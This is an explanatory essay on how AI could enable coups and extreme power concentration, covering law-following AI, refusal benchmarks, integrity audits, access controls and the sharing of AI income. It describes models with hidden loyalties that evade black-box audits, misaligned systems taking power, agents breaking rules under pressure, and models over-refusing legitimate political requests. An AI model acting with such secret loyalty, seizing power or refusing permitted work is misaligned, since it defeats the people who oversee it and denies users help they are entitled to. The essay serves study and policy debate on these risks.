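Open models and strict merger rules could keep the AI market competitive without stopping a few people from taking over a government. A president could buy military drones from ten rival firms and still be the only person the drones obey. Researchers at Forethought, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy consider lasting political control by a small group the gravest danger in this field. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case in the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson discusses the report in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), and Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration.

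### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them.
2. AI could replace those people.
3. A few people could have the most capable AI to themselves.
4. Control gained this way could be very hard to reverse.

History mostly supports the claim about cooperation. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. Workers can also resist and make a coup less profitable. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces to stay out of the way, and the Khmer Rouge found enough helpers to murder a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979. A safer claim is that rulers need many people to obey or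 at least stand aside, which is enough for the rest of the argument.

A ruler who needs many people's help risks refusal from each of them. Suppose an unlawful order requires the cooperation of 100 officials, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If they are replaced by 100 copies of one AI model that also has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the order succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. The contrast is less extreme in practice because real officials influence one another. Because copies tend to act alike, a model that reliably refused would also stop the order everywhere.

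It is unclear how soon AI could replace so many people. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do every human task by 2047, but put the automation of every occupation at 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year difference makes both answers hard to trust. But a coup would need much less than full automation. Longview Philanthropy notes that armies already use drones that wait over an area and pick their own targets. Governments still need people to guard prisons, patrol streets and repair machines, and these people could refuse to cooperate even after AI had replaced the office staff.

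Plotters might also be afraid to rely on AI they could not fully control. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the Forethought report, argues that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to supervise those systems. Misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, might then take power for themselves. This risk should deter careful plotters, but it adds to the danger if a reckless one goes ahead.

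Exclusive access is the weakest of the four premises on present evidence, since open models closely follow the best public closed ones. 80,000 Hours thinks this could change if AI becomes good enough at AI research for each model to help build a better one. The first developer to reach that point might pull far ahead, or the gains might taper off and let others catch up. Some coups wouldn't depend on such a lead, because someone who commands an army of ordinary machines needs them to obey, whether or not other people have equally good models.

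Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, foreign powers intervened, or citizens rebelled or stopped working. Longview and 80,000 Hours argue that AI could make control last by weakening each of these checks. AI systems could keep applying a ruler's wishes after his death, a world government would have no foreign enemies, and automated work and warfare would leave strikers and rebels with little leverage.

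Much of this describes a regime that already controls the world. A new dictator would probably start with one country, and 80,000 Hours accepts that the path from there to making all the important decisions might be long. Other governments would have AI too. Some people suggest that such a regime might make everyone rich, or that a ruler with no fear of losing power would have less reason to torture critics. 80,000 Hours finds these arguments unconvincing, and even if they are right, everyone would still depend on the ruler's goodwill.

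Power may also stay dispersed by default. Voters, journalists, legislators and rich companies would all lose influence to a new ruling group, so they have strong reasons to resist it, though they can only resist what they notice in time. Competition could keep giving ordinary people better models, and existing institutions may adapt. These are good reasons to doubt that extreme concentration is inevitable, but even a fairly sceptical estimate of the risk need not be negligible. Nobody has good evidence for the probabilities involved, but someone who gave a 50 per cent chance to large-scale replacement of officials and soldiers, a 20 per cent chance to a small group then taking control, and a 25 per cent chance to that control lasting would put the overall risk at 2.5 per cent.

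### Three routes to control

80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, which draws largely on the Forethought report, describes how AI developers, military leaders or politicians might seize power. Hadshar's longer profile sorts the danger into three methods: taking over institutions, gaining overwhelming wealth, and interfering with what people can know.

A person who controls the machines that enforce an institution's orders may be able to take over the institution. An army might train its AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law, hackers might take over many systems at once, or systems secretly loyal to a developer or a foreign government might help it seize power. The first seems the most likely because it requires no deception or technical lead. A leader already in office could also gain power gradually by using AI surveillance and policing against opponents, so that soldiers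 never receive one dramatic order they might refuse.

Wealth from AI could make existing institutions matter less. Governments now have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and productive, because workers pay taxes. If most revenue came from AI companies, officials might serve those companies and neglect citizens, as some oil-rich governments neglect theirs. Longview calls this an "intelligence resource curse".

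Hadshar also considers a company or country that outgrows the rest of the world. Suppose a company with 1 per cent of world output grew by 50 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent. Its output relative to everyone else's would rise by about 46 per cent a year, so it would overtake the rest of the world combined after about 12 years and reach 99 per cent of world output after about 24. No company earns even 1 per cent today, and this one would have to keep its advantage for decades. This scenario therefore looks much less likely than a corrupted chain of command, unless AI speeds up growth far more than in this example.

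Interfering with what people know could help either of the other routes succeed. Companies or governments could hide what their AI can do, run personalised persuasion campaigns, or supply AI advisers that secretly favour their makers. In one of Hadshar's invented scenarios, an AI company provides the models that advise a national AI council. When the president tries to block the company's merger, the council forecasts economic collapse, and the president's proposal fails.

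AI models already refuse some requests for political content. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) examined requests for flyers and poems that criticised governments. On average, models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries with permissive speech rules and 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive rules. People may therefore get less help from AI when they want to criticise governments that restrict criticism.

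In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the activity concerned China than when it took place abroad or in an invented country. They also objected more to organising people than to expressing an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This matches research showing that Chinese censorship tends to target collective action more than criticism.

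The experiments cannot show whether regulation, training data or company choices caused the pattern. But it also appeared in open-weight models, so every copy people download may have the same limits. These limits are also harder to see than ordinary censorship, because outsiders can count deleted posts but only the user sees a model's refusal.

### Law-following AI and its hard cases

80,000 Hours warns that people in power might remove a safeguard that gets in their way, so it matters who can switch each one off. Publicizing the risk could also give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble in which each side tries to grab power before the other can. Law-following AI, one of the more developed proposals, directly addresses the loss of people who could refuse orders.

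O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their bosses without regard for the law. A human official may fear prison, a lawsuit or disgrace, while a henchman would avoid breaking the law only to keep its boss out of trouble. In their example, an AI prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a disrespectful prisoner, who loses his eyesight. He could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay. But the AI is not a person he can sue, and in some American states the state would be immune. An AI warden that refused to break the law would prevent the injury.

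*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to ordinary agency law, under which people who act for others must still obey the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that the scholars who attended disagreed about whether lawsuits could restrain private companies that use AI agents. Few disputed that lawsuits would deter government AI agents less than they deter human officials.

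A law could bar AI agents from sensitive government jobs unless they had passed a test of whether they obey the law. Courts could cancel orders issued by uncertified agents, and chips could be designed not to run such agents. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) shows what a test might look like. It gives agents harmless requests that could lead to illegal acts, then checks each action against EU law. It also measures whether agents comply more often when they are shown the relevant law and told to follow it.

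Instructions alone may not be enough to make AI agents a good defence against a president who seeks lasting control, because an agent can break a rule when a manager insists. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models and found that compliance differed by 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions. Financial incentives, demands from managers and pressure from employees all caused large failures. Stating the penalty for a violation could make violations more likely, because an agent might decide that the benefit of breaking the rule outweighed the penalty.

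An order that looks lawful on its face raises a harder problem. Suppose an interior minister orders an AI agent to freeze an opposition party's bank accounts three days before an election. The right official has signed the order, and it cites a real emergency law. The agent estimates a 30 per cent chance that a court would strike down the order, but no court will rule until after the election.

Let *p* be the chance that the order is unlawful, *H* the harm from obeying an unlawful order, and *D* the harm from refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less expected harm when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, or when *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *H*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the agent should refuse only when *p* is above 50 per cent, so it freezes the accounts. If wrongly obeying is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing, the threshold falls to 10 per cent and the agent refuses. Whoever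 chooses those weights is making a political decision. The agent could instead hold the order and ask a judge for a quick ruling, which seems best when a day's delay would do little harm. Doing that for every order would remove most of the speed that made the agent useful.

Predicting a court's decision also has limits, partly because many disputes within the executive branch never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an agent must not call an act lawful just because it expects to hide the evidence, bribe a judge or obtain a pardon. The American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, so a president might argue that an agent has no right to disagree with them. If the agents followed the courts instead, one judge could change the behaviour of every government agent in a day. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases to panels of judges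 chosen at random from around the country.

Existing law may fit AI poorly as well. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act can be harmless when one person does it and harmful when AI does it at great speed or scale. Many laws depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a machine. A group that controlled the legislature could also make its next step legal, and a law-following agent would then help the group take it.

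AI that follows rules too rigidly can also protect bad rulers. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 configurations of models from seven families with requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests. In 57.5 per cent of cases, they engaged with the reasons against the rule but still declined to help. A newsletter post by the same team, Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026), reports that a follow-up found models too deferential when people sought help evading authoritarian measures. Training government AI agents to refuse unlawful orders would therefore be safer than training every model to enforce every rule on the public.

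### Published model specifications and what models do

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of its own specification, argues that publishing the specification lets people tell intended behaviour from mistakes. Outsiders can also look for missing safeguards and test whether models follow the rules. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes Anthropic's specification as telling Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

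OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes "red-line principles" on human safety and rights. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages, the instructions it adds to a conversation, to deliberately make the model less objective. But it does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. That limits the company's moral influence over users but also gives a model fewer grounds to refuse a lawful order that would concentrate power.

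A published specification may not cover the most important models. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* applies to its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A comment in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* warns that a company could run, under different rules, a stronger internal model for research, security or lobbying, and asks for a commitment to keep publishing the true specification. Developers could address both concerns by publishing the rules for internal and government models and announcing every change.

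It also matters who can change the rules. The blogger thezvi notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic has not said who must approve amendments, though he thinks it is too early to make amending the document difficult. A Lawfare article asks where a private company gets the authority to write a "constitution". The constitution's rule against illegitimate power would be more reassuring if someone outside Anthropic had to approve any weakening of it.

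*The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five models on 138 scenarios in which a government or company sought undue control over people. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. The models generally resisted less when requests were less direct. AI judges scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings.

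Hall also sets out the case against such refusals. A request to monitor public services might be ordinary administration or part of a repressive system, and the context available to the model may not show which. A company that makes its models refuse also gains some influence over an elected government. When Anthropic ruled out the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

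*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on a much wider range of requests. It used 576 requests that would change who held power and 192 control requests that models might refuse for other reasons. The power-shifting requests named no method, so a model could not refuse on that ground.

| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
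| User gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| User takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| User takes power from one individual | 13.8% |
| User takes power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Control requests that shift no power | 20.3% |

Models gave at least some help in almost 59 per cent of the cases in which a society would lose power. Not all of that help was necessarily a failure, because taking power can be legitimate, as when a party wins an election. It is more worrying that the user's existing power made little difference, because a safeguard against concentration ought to be much stricter with people who already dominate. Martorell and colleagues found no clear effect within any one type of request. When they combined the types, the odds of refusal rose by about 36 per cent with each step from newcomer to established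 to dominant user.

The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. The average refusal rate across the power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0 per cent for the most permissive model to 35.1 per cent for the strictest, so a determined user could switch to a model that refuses less. Commercial products may behave differently because Martorell and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and used a one-line general instruction.

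### Integrity audits, logs and access controls

An integrity audit checks whether a model serves its stated purpose or has a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits that could only test the model from the outside rarely detected a hidden loyalty, while checking the training data worked better. A government that buys a model for its army should therefore insist that independent auditors can inspect training records as well as test the finished model.

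Each fingerprint in Longview's proposed registry would be a hash, a short code computed from a model's parameters. If the developer registers the code after an audit, an army can compute it again before using the model, and a different result means the file has changed. A matching result shows only that the army has the model the auditors examined, so the registry's value depends on the quality of the audit. The auditors also need secure funding and access that the developer cannot withdraw if it dislikes their findings.

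Access controls limit who can change a model or use its most powerful versions. Some companies keep "helpful-only" models internally, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. A company could log every use of these models and require two people to approve access. If the chief executive can overrule them and delete the log, these controls protect against rogue employees but not the chief executive. A board committee or outside monitor should hold its own copy of the log.

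Governments could treat AI logs as official records that staff must keep, but the volume would make them hard to review. An agency with 10,000 AI agents that each took 500 actions a day would produce 5 million entries daily. If a reviewer could check 200 entries a day, checking them all would take 25,000 people. A team of 25 could check a random sample of one entry in a thousand. They would probably miss a single improper action, but if a campaign involved 1,000 in a day, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one.

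AI reviewers could read far more of the logs than human reviewers could, but someone would have to audit the AI reviewers too. The logs would also contain a lot of information about citizens and officials. Longview suggests limiting what the logs can be used for and having judges control access to them.

### Several authorisations for military systems

A military AI system could require several people to approve an extreme action, such as using armed drones inside the country. Suppose each official has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unlawful order and a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If they act independently, the approval rules compare as follows:

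| Approvals required | Unlawful order goes ahead | Lawful order stalls because officials are unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 5% |
| All three of three | 0.1% | 14% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring any three of five officials to agree gives good protection without causing many delays. But the figures depend on the officials deciding independently. If the president can dismiss all five and appoint friends, their decisions will tend to match and the protection mostly disappears. A better group might include a senior officer, a judge and a member of the opposition. The weapons would also have to enforce the rule, because a written procedure cannot stop a machine that accepts orders from one person.

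A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond and cannot wait for a committee, so the requirement should apply mainly to domestic operations and other actions that allow time for review. Longview also worries about single points of failure in networks of autonomous weapons. An army could divide control among several commands so that no one person or hacker could direct the whole force. But it would need to coordinate those commands in wartime, and each one would be another target for hackers.

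### Whistleblowers and shared access

Someone inside a company or government may be the first to see an attempt to take power. A law can bar retaliation against them, pay for a lawyer and name an official to whom staff can safely report secret information. But automation leaves fewer potential witnesses. At Larkfield, the invented company described earlier, only nine people use the secret model. If they all share in the profits, protection from dismissal may not persuade any of them to speak.

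Longview suggests that AI systems working for governments could report illegal requests themselves. False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a system handles a million requests a year, ten of which are illegal, and it reports 90 per cent of the illegal ones and 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones. It would send about 1,009 reports, of which only nine would be correct. An inspector with access to the logs could investigate the reports privately, whereas automatic public accusations would harm innocent people and soon lose credibility.

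Sharing access to the strongest models could help legislatures and auditors oversee officials who use them. 80,000 Hours favours wide access when it is safe, and otherwise access for several trusted bodies. A legislative committee could use a model to search thousands of contracts, check the government's forecasts or examine the legal argument for an emergency order. Its staff would need the same version the government uses, and enough computing power to run it. They should also compare its answers with those of a model from another developer, because otherwise the committee and the government would have the same blind spots.

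Every new user adds some risk of leaks or misuse, and the president's party may also control the legislature that oversees the president. Giving the opposition and an independent audit office their own access would reduce the risk of one-party oversight. If the president could cut them off, they would probably lose access just when they needed it, so a law should guarantee their access and fund computing that the president does not control.

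## Sharing the income and ownership of AI

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. If governments and companies no longer need most people's work, they may gradually give less weight to what those people want, even while elections continue as before. Politicians, researchers and AI companies have proposed preventing this by sharing AI's income or ownership of AI companies.

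### Why power might follow income

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people influence the economy and the state partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies, and partly by being needed. Governments built schools partly because they wanted productive workers to tax, and extended political rights partly because they wanted motivated soldiers. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, and their spending influences what the economy produces.

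AI could make companies and governments less dependent on people's work. A company that keeps human staff when AI is cheaper loses business to its rivals, and a government that does so may fall behind other countries. This could happen without anyone planning it, because every manager and minister may have a sensible reason to automate. People would still have the vote, but strikes would be much less effective. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against limits on automation.

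Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful organisations look after people who bring in money or who could remove them from power. Parents may always prefer human teachers, for example, but a government that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to pay for schools.

People who lose their economic value would not necessarily lose their political rights. Pensioners earn few wages and cannot strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. Those who expect both losses could answer that pensioners have always lived in countries that needed workers, so their success doesn't show how a state would treat a population with hardly any workers. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment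 might instead lead voters to restrict AI while they still could. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine develop the comparison with oil-rich governments that Longview also makes. They use the term "rentier states" for countries that live mainly on income from a resource.

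Some rentier states have treated their people much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies with resource income of about $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine cite, argue that autocrats provide welfare when they fear revolt. If so, AI surveillance and weapons could remove one of the main reasons autocrats have to provide it.

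Norway is the best counterexample. It gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $1.7 trillion (over $300,000 per person) in a public fund, yet it remains a democracy. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had stable elections, working courts and an honest civil service before it found oil. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This finding is encouraging for democracies that expect large AI revenues, provided their institutions are still strong when the money arrives.

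A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. This is a fair criticism of comparing two countries, but it has less force against a study of many. The economic version of the resource curse holds that oil production crowds out manufacturing. *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (Frankel, 2026) finds that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support this version, but the argument about AI depends mainly on the political one.

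Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be taking hold when AI revenue matters as much to a state as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia, or mining in Congo. For comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's state revenue in 2022. But Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, almost the same share as Norway gets from oil. This warning sign is therefore of little use in judging how a government treats its citizens unless one also looks at its institutions.

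AI also differs from oil in that it does not run out, so rulers who depend on AI income would have less reason to develop other industries. But an AI company must keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals, and cheap open models could drive down its prices and profits. More of the gains would then go to AI's users, leaving less profit for a state to live on.

### A government's budget when labour's share halves

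Suppose a country's national income is 1,000, of which workers receive 60 per cent and owners 40 per cent. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 15 per cent. AI then cuts the workers' share to 30 per cent.

| Situation | Wages | Profits | Tax from wages | Tax from profits | Total tax | Share from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 400 | 180 | 60 | 240 | 75% |
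| Labour's share halves | 300 | 700 | 90 | 105 | 195 | 46% |
| Government raises profit tax to 21.4% | 300 | 700 | 90 | 150 | 240 | 38% |
| National income doubles, original tax rates | 600 | 1,400 | 180 | 210 | 390 | 46% |
| The extra 300 of profit goes abroad untaxed | 300 | 700 | 90 | 60 | 150 | 60% |

Revenue falls by 19 per cent when labour's share halves, but a modest rise in the profit tax makes up the loss. Growth could also make it up. If national income doubled, total wages would return to 600 and the government would have far more to spend than before. In both cases, however, the government would depend less on workers than it did at the start, so the problem that worries Kulveit and colleagues would remain.

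In Athey and Scott Morton's model of a foreign AI supplier, the importing country loses 37.5 per cent of its tax revenue because it cannot tax the new profits.

Raising taxes on wages would not help much. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, gives a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of national income:

Maximum labour tax = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

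Here α is the share of income that goes to owners, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5 to about 23 per cent of national income when labour's share drops from 60 to 30 per cent. The maximum approaches zero as labour's share does.

### Who would control each remedy

| Remedy | Who would hold control | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
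| Windfall commitment | The company that makes the promise | OpenAI has dropped its profit cap |
| Public wealth fund | Whoever votes the fund's shares and sets its payments | A US Senate bill and several looser proposals |
| Taxes on compute, AI use or AI profits | The legislature | Several American proposals |
| Computing time for citizens | Citizens, within limits that the state and data centre owners set | No firm plan from any major government |
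| Nonprofit ownership | The nonprofit's board | The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI |

In a windfall commitment, a company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. If it promised half of its annual profits above $500 billion and then earned $800 billion, it would give away $150 billion. The promise costs nothing unless the company becomes extraordinarily successful, so companies might agree to it early. But they may abandon it when it starts to matter. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns so that profits above a certain level would benefit the world, then removed the limit. A commitment would be more reliable if outsiders could enforce it in court. Anthropic's planned charitable fund would hold shares from the start, rather than receive money only after a windfall.

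A public wealth fund would own shares in AI companies for the public. OpenAI suggested one in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas it described as exploratory. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly discussing a plan for each leading AI company to give 5 per cent of its equity to an American fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values OpenAI's contribution at $42.6 billion and finds no sign that the other companies had agreed. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of OpenAI's contribution each year, every American would get about $6 a year.

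Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 per cent annual payment would give each American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, published in August, notes that companies or shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

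The bill's two aims, income and control, could conflict. Unless the companies paid large dividends, the fund would have to sell about 5 per cent of its shares every year to make the payments, and its stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent after ten years. If the companies' value fell, citizens who had come to rely on the payments would lose income. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses, and the government would indeed have paid nothing for the shares.

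President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes with AI companies, but IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that no details were public as of July. His administration has already bought stakes in other industries. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including one with the chipmaker Intel. The income from these stakes goes to the government with no specified use. Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, sees no rule that would direct money from AI shares to people harmed by AI. In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), by the member of parliament Byrne, calls for a similar measure, a National AI Dividend Fund.

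Taxes leave companies in private hands and let elected legislators decide how to spend the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several American proposals:

- a federal charge on each token that AI companies process, from the investor Mark Cuban
- a 10 per cent surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, from Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo
- a 3 per cent levy on revenue from model use, from Anthropic's Dario Amodei
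- a tax on data centres' energy, from Senator Elizabeth Warren

A fixed charge per token would work badly. The same paper cites an estimate by Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan, that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 tax on tokens that cost $10 would be 20 times their price a year later. Companies also decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the tax by dividing the same text into fewer tokens. Weinberg's surcharge and Amodei's levy avoid both problems because they are based on the amount paid. Friedman also warns that taxing domestic providers would favour foreign ones. A government could avoid this by taxing all sales to its residents.

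The choice of tax affects concentration too. A tax on compute raises costs for a university running an open model as well as for a frontier developer, while a tax on unusually high profits falls mainly on companies with market power. Economists also disagree about when to tax AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) presents a model in which taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

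AI revenue is still too small to replace wage taxes. Amodei's 3 per cent levy would have raised about $2 billion a year from Anthropic at its August 2026 revenue, which the US government spends in a few hours.

Grants of computing time would give citizens something they could use, sell or pool. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's April paper treats access to AI as just as basic as literacy or electricity, which is not a promise of free computing. If a country of 10 million people reserved 100,000 chips for its citizens, each person would get about 88 chip-hours a year, worth roughly $260 at $3 an hour. A union or town could pool its members' hours to run its own model. But if most people sold their hours to large companies, the grant would amount to a small cash payment. It would also do little for citizens' independence if the data centre's owner could cut them off.

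Nonprofit ownership is the only one of these remedies already operating on a large scale. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and the rest was rights to more shares. The foundation is now the largest US charity, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave about $41 million in grants during 2025, roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held. It can spend much more in future, but the public cannot vote out its board if it doesn't.

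### Wealth without power, and power in a fund

Payments could make people rich but still leave them powerless. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live comfortably on state payments while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. The government would no longer depend on its people, and it could threaten to stop the payments they relied on.

A secure income gives people some power, because they can turn down a bad employer, pay for a lawyer or support a political campaign. How secure the income is depends on who can change it. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents since 1982, but the payment has dropped from a peak of more than $3,200 in 2022 to $1,200 in 2026, and the state also uses the fund to support its budget. A government would find it harder to threaten people's payments if they had a constitutional right to a fixed share of the fund's income.

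Owners may lose power even if their ownership is secure. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of England's landed aristocracy, which lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its great wealth. A public fund that held shares only in today's AI companies could lose influence in the same way, so it should be able to acquire shares in new ones.

Voting shares would give the public more control only if the public controls the fund. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises this concern about Sanders's bill, which would give a seven-member commission half the votes and half the board seats at each company. The commission could block any shareholder decision, and it would win most votes outright because some other shareholders never vote. A president who wanted lasting control would have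 a strong reason to fill the commission with allies.

The state would also have a financial interest in the companies it regulates. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help that company grow. An antitrust case or a strict safety rule could reduce the value of the public's own shares. Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) defends public stakes and argues that critics overlook their civic benefits. Those benefits depend on citizens having a real say in how the fund uses its stakes.

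Norway's fund is a less useful precedent for AI than its admirers suggest, because it invests only abroad and so doesn't give the government control of Norwegian companies. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) also argues that AI companies are a poor fit for a model built on natural resources.

Taking away the fund's votes would reduce the danger from the state, but would leave citizens with income and no control. A better compromise might be to let citizens direct the votes attached to their own share of the fund, or choose one of several independent managers to vote on their behalf. Many people would ignore the choice, as small shareholders often do, but a president would find it harder to gain control of several managers than of one commission. To raise ordinary revenue, a tax on AI profits seems safer than a large voting stake because it gives the government money without a seat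 on the board.

### What evidence on labour's share would show

The view makes two predictions that need separate tests. The first is that AI will greatly reduce labour's share of income. Evidence for this would be a fall of several percentage points within a few years, across many countries and mostly in the industries that adopted AI fastest. The prediction would look wrong if AI did much of the work in offices and factories but labour's share stayed near 60 per cent because people found other well-paid jobs. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence, as of July 2026, that AI had widely disrupted the labour market. This counts only slightly against the view, because the view is mostly about AI that can replace nearly all workers.

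Labour's share of income can also be misleading. It can fall because companies gain market power and raise prices, even if AI replaces no one. Because the pay of AI researchers and executives counts as labour income, the share can stay high while most workers do badly. Researchers should therefore also track how many adults can live on what they earn and how much of each government's revenue comes from ordinary wages. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make.

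Kulveit and colleagues also predict that governments will neglect people whose work they no longer need. Economists could test this by comparing similar democracies as their reliance on wage taxes changes. If those that relied less on wage taxes cut schools, restricted protest or ignored voters more often, the prediction would be much stronger. If they behaved like Norway, even a collapse in labour's share of income would mainly be a problem of distributing income, which taxes and payments can solve.

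## The safety case for fewer developers or agreements between them

Competition law, open models and public computing would all spread control of AI more widely. Some researchers and company leaders think this could be dangerous, because each additional developer of very capable AI might cut corners on safety, have its model stolen or refuse to slow down. They would prefer fewer developers, or an agreement among the leading ones on limits.

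### Why fewer developers might be safer

A developer that spends two more months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) draws on earlier work that treats this as a collective action problem. Every developer would be better off if they all took more care, but each expects to lose by going first. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to each developer's doubt that the others would follow.

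Many developers with dangerous models are also harder to secure than one. Suppose thieves have a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing any given developer's model. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 23 per cent with five developers and 64 per cent with twenty. A single project would attract more thieves, but its yearly risk would have to more than quadruple before a theft became more likely than with five developers.

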